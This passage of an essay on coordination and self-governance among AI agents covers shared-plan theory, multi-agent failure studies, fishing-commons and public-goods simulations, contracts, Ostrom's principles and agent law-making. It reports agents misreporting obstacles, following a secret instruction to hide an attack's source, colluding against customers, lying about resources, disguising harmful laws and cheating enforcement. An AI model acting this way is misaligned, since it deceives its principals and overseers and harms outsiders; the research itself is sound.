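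When agents belong to different firms, motive is the harder problem. A carrier's agent that has found a better-paid job may have reason to let the others think it is still looking for a lorry. The firms can sign a contract that requires notice within thirty minutes and charges a carrier that fails to give it. An ordinary rule then requires the carrier to tell the others, whether or not it cares about Monday's shift.

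### Dividing the work

Joint intention theory explains when a team should stop but barely covers who does what. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed this gap in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996), which developed a theory called SharedPlans. A group has a full shared plan when its members agree on a recipe (a set of steps that would achieve the goal), each step has a member or subgroup that can do it and has committed to it, and the members are committed to one another's success.

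Grosz and Kraus distinguished intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. The carrier's agent intends to hire a lorry, and it intends that the seller's agent find the parts. The second intention doesn't require the carrier's agent to look for parts, but it rules out actions that would hinder the seller, such as sending the lorry to a depot that closes before the parts are ready. It also gives the carrier's agent a reason to pass on the depot's opening hours.

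Groups rarely have a complete plan at the start, so the theory allows partial ones. The agents can begin once they are committed to the goal and to working out the missing steps. Each agent needs to know that the others have a way to do their parts of the job, but doesn't need to know what it is. This suits firms that want to keep their suppliers and prices secret from each other.

### Teams that fail although everyone wants the same thing

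Language-model teams usually get a common goal from their designer, so their failures indicate how much can still go wrong when agents share a goal. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure types. They analysed seven systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company, and used MAST to label 1,642 records of agents at work. The table gives each type's share of the failures.

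| Area | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier conversation (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
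| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Nearly a fifth of the failures (18.6%) involved agents that didn't know when to stop or stopped too early, so the team had no reliable shared belief about whether it had reached its goal. Other failures came from poor communication. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor, which kept failing to log in and never asked. Withheld information, ignored input and unasked questions together made up under 10% of failures, so a duty to tell the others would have prevented only a minority of them. Many of the rest, such as repeated steps, could also happen to an agent working alone.

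Those systems ran on models that are now out of date. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different principal and had files the others couldn't see. The researchers identified 20 failure types: five in finding and using other agents, five in keeping records consistent, four in checking claims, and six in conduct, such as leaking a principal's secrets. They don't give a rate for each type, partly because each model ran in its own software, so the effects of the model and the software are hard to separate.

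Nearly half of the 488 scenarios were legal tasks in which every agent wanted the same document finished. The lead agent could see a directory of colleagues, but it often contacted them only if its instructions said which files they held. In a zoning case, the lead wrote that nobody had supplied the text of the local ordinance, although the only other agent in the system had it. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1 because the score measured only the finished document, not how the team had worked.

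Leads also submitted their work before colleagues had replied, more often in larger teams. In an antitrust case, the specialist who held the key expert report was still preparing an assessment when the lead filed the memorandum. The specialist tried to send the assessment anyway, then saved it to a folder. The lead had ended the joint effort without telling the others, which violates the third condition.

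An agent can report a problem as required and still mislead its team. In one test, a team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one agent could reach the internet. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so it told the other agents that it had no access, and the team scored zero. It never tried a direct request from the command line, which worked for a different agent in the same position. Cohen and Levesque's definition depends on what agents believe, so a false report that the goal is impossible ends a joint effort just as a true one does. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another's factual claim. A team therefore needs a rule that members report bad news and a rule that someone confirms it before everyone gives up.

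### Five fishers and one lake

Many agents have interests that overlap only in part. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested this case with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If it falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

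The agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, forever. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they empty the lake in the third month. Each agent ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 for a year at the sustainable rate. All five would be better off with restraint, but each would prefer that the others cut back the most.

The prompts encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Across the lake and two similar scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. Poor foresight seems to have been as much of a problem as selfishness. Survival improved when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21%.

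An agreement among the fishers didn't bind newcomers. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs the original four talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no other way to restrain it.

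More recent models have faced a harsher version. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave each fisher a minimum need of seven tons per round, and an agent that ran out of savings starved. The lake could supply 50 tons a round, and the five agents needed only 35. Before the agents could write their own rules, the fishery lasted all twelve rounds in 29 of 40 runs, but only 21 runs had no starvation. When the lake's capacity gradually shrank to 65 tons, the figures fell to 8 and 2, although the total supply was still just enough for everyone if they saved early. Because of the starvation rule, these rates can't be compared with the 2024 ones. The eight models also didn't include the strongest available, so the study doesn't show how those would do. It does show that an obvious common interest, with plenty of fish for everyone, isn't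 enough for many current models.

### Reasoning models and the common pot

In the public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents add to a common resource instead of taking from one. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens to keep or put in a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens (1.6 / 7) for each token it contributed, so it always ended up with more by keeping its tokens. But if everyone contributed everything, each agent finished the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if everyone kept theirs.

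Among the traditional models, Llama-3.3-70B gave the most, averaging 18.7 tokens, about the same as people in an earlier version of the game (18.3). Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave the least, averaging 5.4 tokens and giving five or fewer in 69% of cases. Other reasoning models were less extreme. The medium setting of o3-mini stayed close to ten tokens whatever happened, which looks more like a habit than a calculation. Two of the five reasoning variants were run only once, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

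The prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for, so the results reflect the models' default tendencies. When agents are instructed to maximise their own points, the difference between the two kinds of model mostly disappears. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models that instruction in four one-off games of this general type. The newer models nearly always refused to cooperate, with or without reasoning, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's tendency to cooperate as a substitute for a common goal, because the principal's instructions can easily override that tendency.

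### Cooperation between agents that want different things

Tewolde and colleagues then asked whether changing the game could get agents that care only about their own points to cooperate. One of their games was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the transfers cancel out. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does. Any transfer above 1 point would have the same effect.

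In game theory, a mediator chooses moves for players who delegate to it, rather than settling disputes between them. Its plan is public. For example, the plan might be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Under this plan, if the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating and defecting give the same payoff. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice, and neither player has to trust the other.

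The remaining mechanisms were repetition, in which agents kept the same partner, and reputation, in which partners changed every round but could see each other's records. The agents wrote the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% means that the agents earned what they would if all defected, and 100% means that they earned what they would if all cooperated. The last column shows the results after a simulated population had shifted towards the models that earned most.

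| Mechanism | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 23% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all these mechanisms except the shorter form of reputation can sustain cooperation equally well among perfectly rational players, so the large differences come from how the models handled them. Reputation did worst because agents seldom rewarded good conduct. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Contracts did best partly because the whole group needed only one well-designed proposal, and the choice that followed was simple.

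This is the best experimental evidence that agents can do without a shared goal, but it applies to games in which everyone knows the payoffs, sees the moves and automatically pays what the contract requires. Real negotiations seldom meet any of these conditions. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' contract scenarios, the two sides filed matching, valid agreements 175 times. In 73 of those agreements, a different deal would have made at least one side better off and neither worse off.

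### The case against a common aim

Setting and pursuing collective aims is one of Parsons's four functions, and *Governance by Design* finds the institutions for it especially weak among OpenClaw's agents. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought a large society shouldn't have a common goal.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek imagined that tin had become scarcer. Its price rises, and users all over the world cut back or switch to something else. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. To achieve the same result, a planner would have to collect facts that are scattered among thousands of people and quickly go out of date.

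In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79), Hayek also argued that people with a common goal have to agree on which ends matter most, and that in a large population they never will. He thought they could more easily agree on general rules of property and contract, which let each person pursue their own ends and gain from dealing with people whose ends they don't share or even know.

Both arguments apply well to agents of different firms. Suppose a buyer wants parts, the seller wants to be paid and the carrier wants a full lorry on the return trip. A price and a contract coordinate all three, and debating a common purpose would only delay the delivery. The social network Moltbook offers weak support. A study cited in *Governance by Design* found that Moltbook's agents succeeded in only 6.7% of the tasks they attempted cooperatively, yet about 90,000 of them were active there during the period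 of the analysis.

### Where prices and contracts fall short

Prices can't protect something that nobody owns. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) explains this with H. Scott Gordon's 1954 model of fisheries, in which competition eliminates all the gains from a resource that is open to everyone. Suppose each boat on a lake costs €100 a day to run and brings in €200 a day, minus €10 for every boat on the lake. Five boats earn a profit of €50 each, or €250 in total. But while there is any profit, other owners have a reason to launch boats. With ten boats, each brings in €100, which only covers its running cost, so nobody gains anything from the lake. The paper also notes that researchers recognised the same danger for artificial agents as early as 1993.

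Agents can exhaust digital resources in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a team that shares a daily pool of credits for an online service. An agent that uses fewer credits leaves more for the others to take, and an agent may overlook the need to make the pool last unless someone states it explicitly.

A shared goal is only one solution, though. The owners could divide the credits into fixed allowances, or sell permits for 50 tons of fish a month and let the holders trade them. Reid and colleagues point to research on commons that have survived through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Agents can follow such rules for selfish reasons. But somebody has to set the 50-ton limit, which requires the group to decide how much fish it wants left next year. So the users of a commons need to agree on a limit, which is a much smaller common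 aim than a joint plan for fishing.

Agents can also need a common goal in an emergency. Suppose malicious code is spreading between agents in three marketplaces and can be stopped only if all three suspend trading within minutes. Every operator wants it stopped, but the first to close loses business to the others, and there is no time to negotiate compensation. Hayek himself accepted that a free society may have to organise temporarily around a single purpose during a war or natural disaster. He also warned that emergencies have often been a pretext for taking away people's freedoms. The operators could reduce the risks of delay and abuse by agreeing beforehand on who can order a suspension, what evidence is required, and when the suspension ends automatically.

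Even in an emergency, agents that officially share a goal may pursue different ones. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' security scenarios, an analyst's records showed that an attack came from one machine, but the lead agent had a secret instruction from its principal to conceal this and isolated a different machine. When the analyst objected, the lead refused to change the target, and the analyst's final record also named the wrong machine. The shared goal didn't stop the lead from following its secret instruction, which is a reason to give someone else the power to act on the analyst's evidence.

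### When the common goal is the problem

Whether a shared goal is good depends on whom it harms. If ten carriers commit to keeping freight rates high, each will warn the others about a rival's discount or a regulator's questions. This duty to warn one another makes a cartel more dependable, just as it does a rescue team. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the cooperation their mechanisms produce could be collusion against people outside the game. A contract that fines carriers for cutting prices would work just as well as one that fines fishing boats for overfishing.

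How readily agents collude depends on the setting. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated markets, some models colluded almost every time a prompt suggested it, others refused, and none colluded without a suggestion. But in Lin and colleagues' Cournot market, the firms divided the products between them without any such prompt. An operator has to judge a joint plan by its effects on customers, who took no part in making it, because how well the agents work together doesn't show whether the plan is helpful or harmful.

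## Making and changing rules

A catch limit that sustains a lake's fish can wipe them out if conditions change. In Piatti and colleagues' fishing game, agents could safely catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, because the remaining 50 tons doubled. Suppose pollution reduces the lake's capacity to 65 tons. A catch of 50 tons then leaves 15, which grow to 30, and the agents can take all 30 the next month without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, they would need a way to lower the limit to about 32 tons.

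### Rules that traders can plan on

Rules are useful partly because they stay the same. Suppose a marketplace requires a certain label on every parcel, and a seller can buy a €1,200 machine that saves it €100 a month in labelling. If there is a chance p each month that the marketplace changes the label and makes the machine useless, the machine saves 100/p on average. It is worth buying only if

p < 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%.

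If the label changes about twice a year, p is about 17% and a sensible seller won't buy the machine. AI agents can read a new rule in seconds, but the firms they act for still own machines, lorries and stock that suit the old rule.

Hart's rules of change, which settle who may alter the other rules and how, give a group some stability and flexibility. The seller can rely on the label until the operator announces a new one, and a few months' notice reduces the loss from the change.

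Practice can also drift away from a rule without anybody deciding to change it. Traders might stop refusing parcels with the wrong label, and within weeks the correct label is optional in practice, even if the published rule still requires it. The new practice may suit new conditions well, but newcomers can't look it up, and a few stubborn agents can steer the drift, as they did when they overturned conventions in the naming game. Members can amend a rule deliberately, usually by a vote, which produces a text and a date. An outside designer can change the rules without asking the members, as a marketplace operator does when it edits its page. A model developer may do so by accident, if a new version of its model interprets an old rule differently.

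### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that managed shared resources themselves, without dividing them into private property or handing them to a central authority. Some of these arrangements lasted and others failed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight principles for making them last:

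1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on what members take and contribute suit local conditions.
3. The people whom the rules affect take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are members themselves or answer to the members.
5. Penalties for violations are graduated.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities don't challenge the members' right to run their own institution.
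8. Large systems consist of smaller ones in layers, with local groups at the base.

Letting the people affected by rules help change them supports another principle, that rules should suit local conditions. Fishers on a lake are the first to notice when their nets come up half empty, so a catch limit is more likely to be adjusted as fish stocks change if they have a say in it.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as the 50-ton limit. Collective-choice rules govern how members change the operational ones, for example by a majority vote. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in setting the collective-choice rules. Higher-level rules are harder to change. The fishers can therefore revise the catch limit every season without also reconsidering who can vote.

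### A right to vote that software can check

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, translated six of the eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. A computer can run the result as a program. One axiom gives an agent the institutional power to vote on an issue if the ballot is open, the agent is a member, and the agent has not already voted. An outsider can still send a message that looks like a vote, and a member can send two, but the outsider's message and the member's second one don't count.

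Suppose four members share 100 units of water, and each asks for 40. The current rule is a queue, so the first two get 40 each and the others get nothing. The "head", the agent that runs ballots, opens a vote on the allocation method. The members vote for rationing, and the head closes the ballot. The head then has a duty to declare the result that follows from the votes and the agreed counting method. Its declaration changes the rule, so each member can now have up to, say, 25 units. Members can vote in the same way on the counting method, which is a rule one level above the allocation method.

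In simulations, the principles helped institutions last and keep their members. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind, but the simulations can't show that. They left nested systems for later work, and they satisfied the principle about outside authorities by not simulating any. They also defined no constitutional rules and kept the head's role fixed. Their agents chose from allocation methods that the researchers had written, so the work doesn't show whether agents could invent a good rule themselves.

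### Agents that write their own laws

In GovSim-SelfGovern, the version of the fishing game in which agents can starve, Rehm let language-model agents make and change their own laws. After each round's catch, five agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects laws that break the game's basic constraints, for instance by creating resources from nothing. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid proposal and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority vote then runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

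Rehm used eight models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral. Each model played five runs per condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition. The five agents again needed 35 tons a round. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had voted someone out.

| Catch the lake can sustain each round | Successes without laws | Successes with laws |
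|---|---|---|
| 50 tons throughout | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Falls from 50 to 32.5 tons | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Falls from 50 to 28 tons | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

When fish were abundant, law-making raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%. This is encouraging but not conclusive. Taken alone, the result has a p-value of 0.035, so chance would rarely produce so large a difference, but the p-value rises to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons. Nearly half of the net gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successes in five runs to four. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one.

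The advantage disappeared when the lake could no longer feed everyone. A sustainable yield of 28 tons supports four agents, so the group had to build up savings early or lose a member. The agents often proposed removing a member but seldom agreed to it. About 17% of their 2,171 valid proposals across the three kinds of lake would have immediately removed a member named on the ballot. Only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposals for catch limits.

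Other changes helped more than the right to make laws. When Rehm started the harshest game with 100 units in the treasury, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length also produced 11 successes, but all of them involved removing members. When one agent could enact laws alone, 6 runs succeeded, but that agent also enacted fewer laws than the voting groups did, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dictatorship itself.

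How a ballot presents a law can matter as much as what the law does. In a separate test with about 2,400 ballots, models approved removing an agent 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent and the removal was immediate. They approved it 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis, so that the list of immediate effects showed nobody leaving. Most of these voters had noticed the removal, since they mentioned it when explaining their votes. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced approval to 33%. An agent that wants a harmful law passed can therefore improve its chances by postponing the harm. A marketplace could counter this by testing each proposal against likely future conditions and telling voters who would be harmed.

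Somebody also has to check that a law's code matches its description. One law in the harshest game was described as a "fair lottery" to decide who would stay, but its code kept whoever had been in the group for the shortest time. All five agents had apparently started together, in which case the order of names in the program's list decided who stayed. The law passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including its author. The run then finished without starvation, so it counts as a good outcome under the measure of success.

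### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns and had them govern the towns for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. The starting rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, among other things. Agents could propose laws and vote on them at the town hall, and a proposal passed with 70% approval.

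| Town | Voting | New constitutional articles | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderate, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Mixed | The most votes, with approval close to 55% | 15 | 3 | 237, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few proposals, mostly approved | 0 | 0 | Many within four days |
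| GPT-5-mini | No votes | 0 | 0 | Few |

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and saw similar overall patterns, but they report one representative run per town and make no statistical claims about the models. The results show that the same constitution can lead to very different politics, but they don't show how often each outcome occurs or justify ranking the models as lawmakers.

They are also weak evidence that making laws kept anyone alive. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, examined the published logs and found that the agents seem to have died from running out of energy, not from crime. The Gemini town kept all ten members despite constant crime, while the GPT-5-mini town had hardly any crime and lost all its members.

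A long constitution doesn't show that a town is well governed either. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, though they note that the Claude town's many proposals suggest real engagement. Ten agents running on the same model may simply tend to agree. The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases of agents misrepresenting their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits when asking others for some.

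The mixed town may have shown drift in practice. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the better-behaved agents around them. Part of it could also come from which model played which character. One character, Anchor, has an instruction in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict". Grok played Anchor in the all-Grok town, but Gemini played it in the mixed town.

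### What enforcement adds

Nothing in the original town enforced its prohibitions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues built a smaller version of the town and added enforcement. They carried out 79 main runs of two or three simulated days each, with three to five runs per condition. Every agent used the same Grok model, which they chose because the original Grok town had been so violent.

When software blocked every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or commit arson, there were no crimes in any of the 18 runs. Punishing agents afterwards was much less effective. Once agents could report crimes from anywhere, a signed record of every action raised the share of reports that led to a proven case from 42% to 92%. But the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Anchor, an agent instructed to cause conflict, committed 86% of the crimes in that comparison,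 so the result mostly reflects that agent's behavior.

Even if software blocks crimes, somebody still has to decide what counts as a crime. In some runs, the software allowed a limited number of each type of crime. In one of these runs, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. A fixed list of forbidden actions can fail in the same way when agents find a harmful action that isn't on it, so the system needs a procedure for adding to the list.

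The study also tested what happens when the rule-enforcer cheats. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When the organisations checked one another's actions independently, the same cheating failed. An honest central operator prevented crime as well as the independent checks did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the technology behind the checks, but they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

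The agents could have proposed removing members of the cheating organisation, but none did. This is only weak evidence that agents tolerate bad institutions, because the runs lasted two days and the prompts told the agents that reported crimes would be proven. It does show that a procedure for change only helps if someone notices that the institution is failing and then uses the procedure.

The study also found that the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 across three runs with identical settings and no enforcement. Someone comparing two towns with one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the model or the rules.

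### Who should have the last word

The best argument for letting agents make their own rules is that they know the conditions. A carrier's agent that deals with a warehouse every day may learn that the warehouse gate closes at six and take less than an hour to propose a better delivery window, while a committee of managers might take a month. Rules also work better when those who must follow and enforce them have accepted them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, for example, buyers join a boycott only if the shared rules serve them well enough.

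An agent's vote should count as its firm's consent only if the firm authorized the agent to cast it, because the firm bears the consequences of a bad rule. Ostrom's principle is that people affected by rules should take part in changing them. In a market of AI agents, those people include the agents' principals and often their customers, so the principle supports letting agents vote as delegates, but not letting their votes replace those of the people they act for.

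Agents can also make rules that benefit themselves or their principals but harm outsiders. A cartel of carriers could pass a minimum freight rate unanimously, because the customers who would pay it have no vote. Future users have no vote either, and fishers who plan to leave the lake next month lose nothing by abolishing the catch limit today. More participation by current members wouldn't solve either problem.

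Copies create another danger. Suppose a marketplace gives every agent a vote and passes rules with 70% approval, as in Emergence World. An owner who faces ten opposing agents needs c copies such that

c / (c + 10) ≥ 0.7.

With 24 copies, the owner has 24 of 34 votes, or 70.6%, and can pass any rule. Giving each firm one vote prevents this if a register reliably shows which agents belong to the same owner. But the votes still aren't independent if most firms leave the decision to the same model.

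An agent can gain an advantage from a procedure even when everyone accepts it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which agents in conflict agreed to settle it with a performance tournament. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

These dangers don't justify requiring human approval for every change, because that would sacrifice most of the speed and local knowledge. Ghoroghi suggests deciding which rules need more protection by using a criterion that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed in 1962. For each type of decision, they would choose the procedure that minimizes the sum of the expected harm to people who didn't agree to it and the effort of reaching agreement. Requiring unanimity protects every member but makes agreement hard to reach, while letting one member decide takes little effort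 but exposes the others to harm.

Ghoroghi adapts this to situations where nobody can estimate the probabilities. A rule should be hard to amend if the worst harm that amending it could do to absent or future people exceeds the worst harm that could come from being stuck with it. By this test, the marketplace should make a safety check on brake parts hard to amend, because dropping it could kill drivers. It can leave the colour of parcel labels to the traders' agents. Between these extremes, people can set limits within which agents may act. In Ghoroghi's office building example, a tenant's agent may relax the permitted temperature range by up to one degree.

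Human control over the entrenched rules conflicts with Ostrom's principle that outside authorities should leave the members' institution alone. That principle is more persuasive for villagers, who govern their own lives, than for agents that act on behalf of others. But human control shouldn't mean control by whoever runs the servers, since an operator may have a stake in the outcome, as the cheating host did. The firms should have a say in changes to the entrenched rules, including changes the operator wants, and so should representatives of the people outside the market who bear the risks.

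Urgent changes are harder because a lake's fish stock can shrink before a committee meets. Agents could be allowed to lower the catch limit immediately but need human approval to raise it. However, a lower limit might leave a member with less than it needs to survive. An automatic end date, as for an emergency suspension, would at least limit how long a mistake could last.
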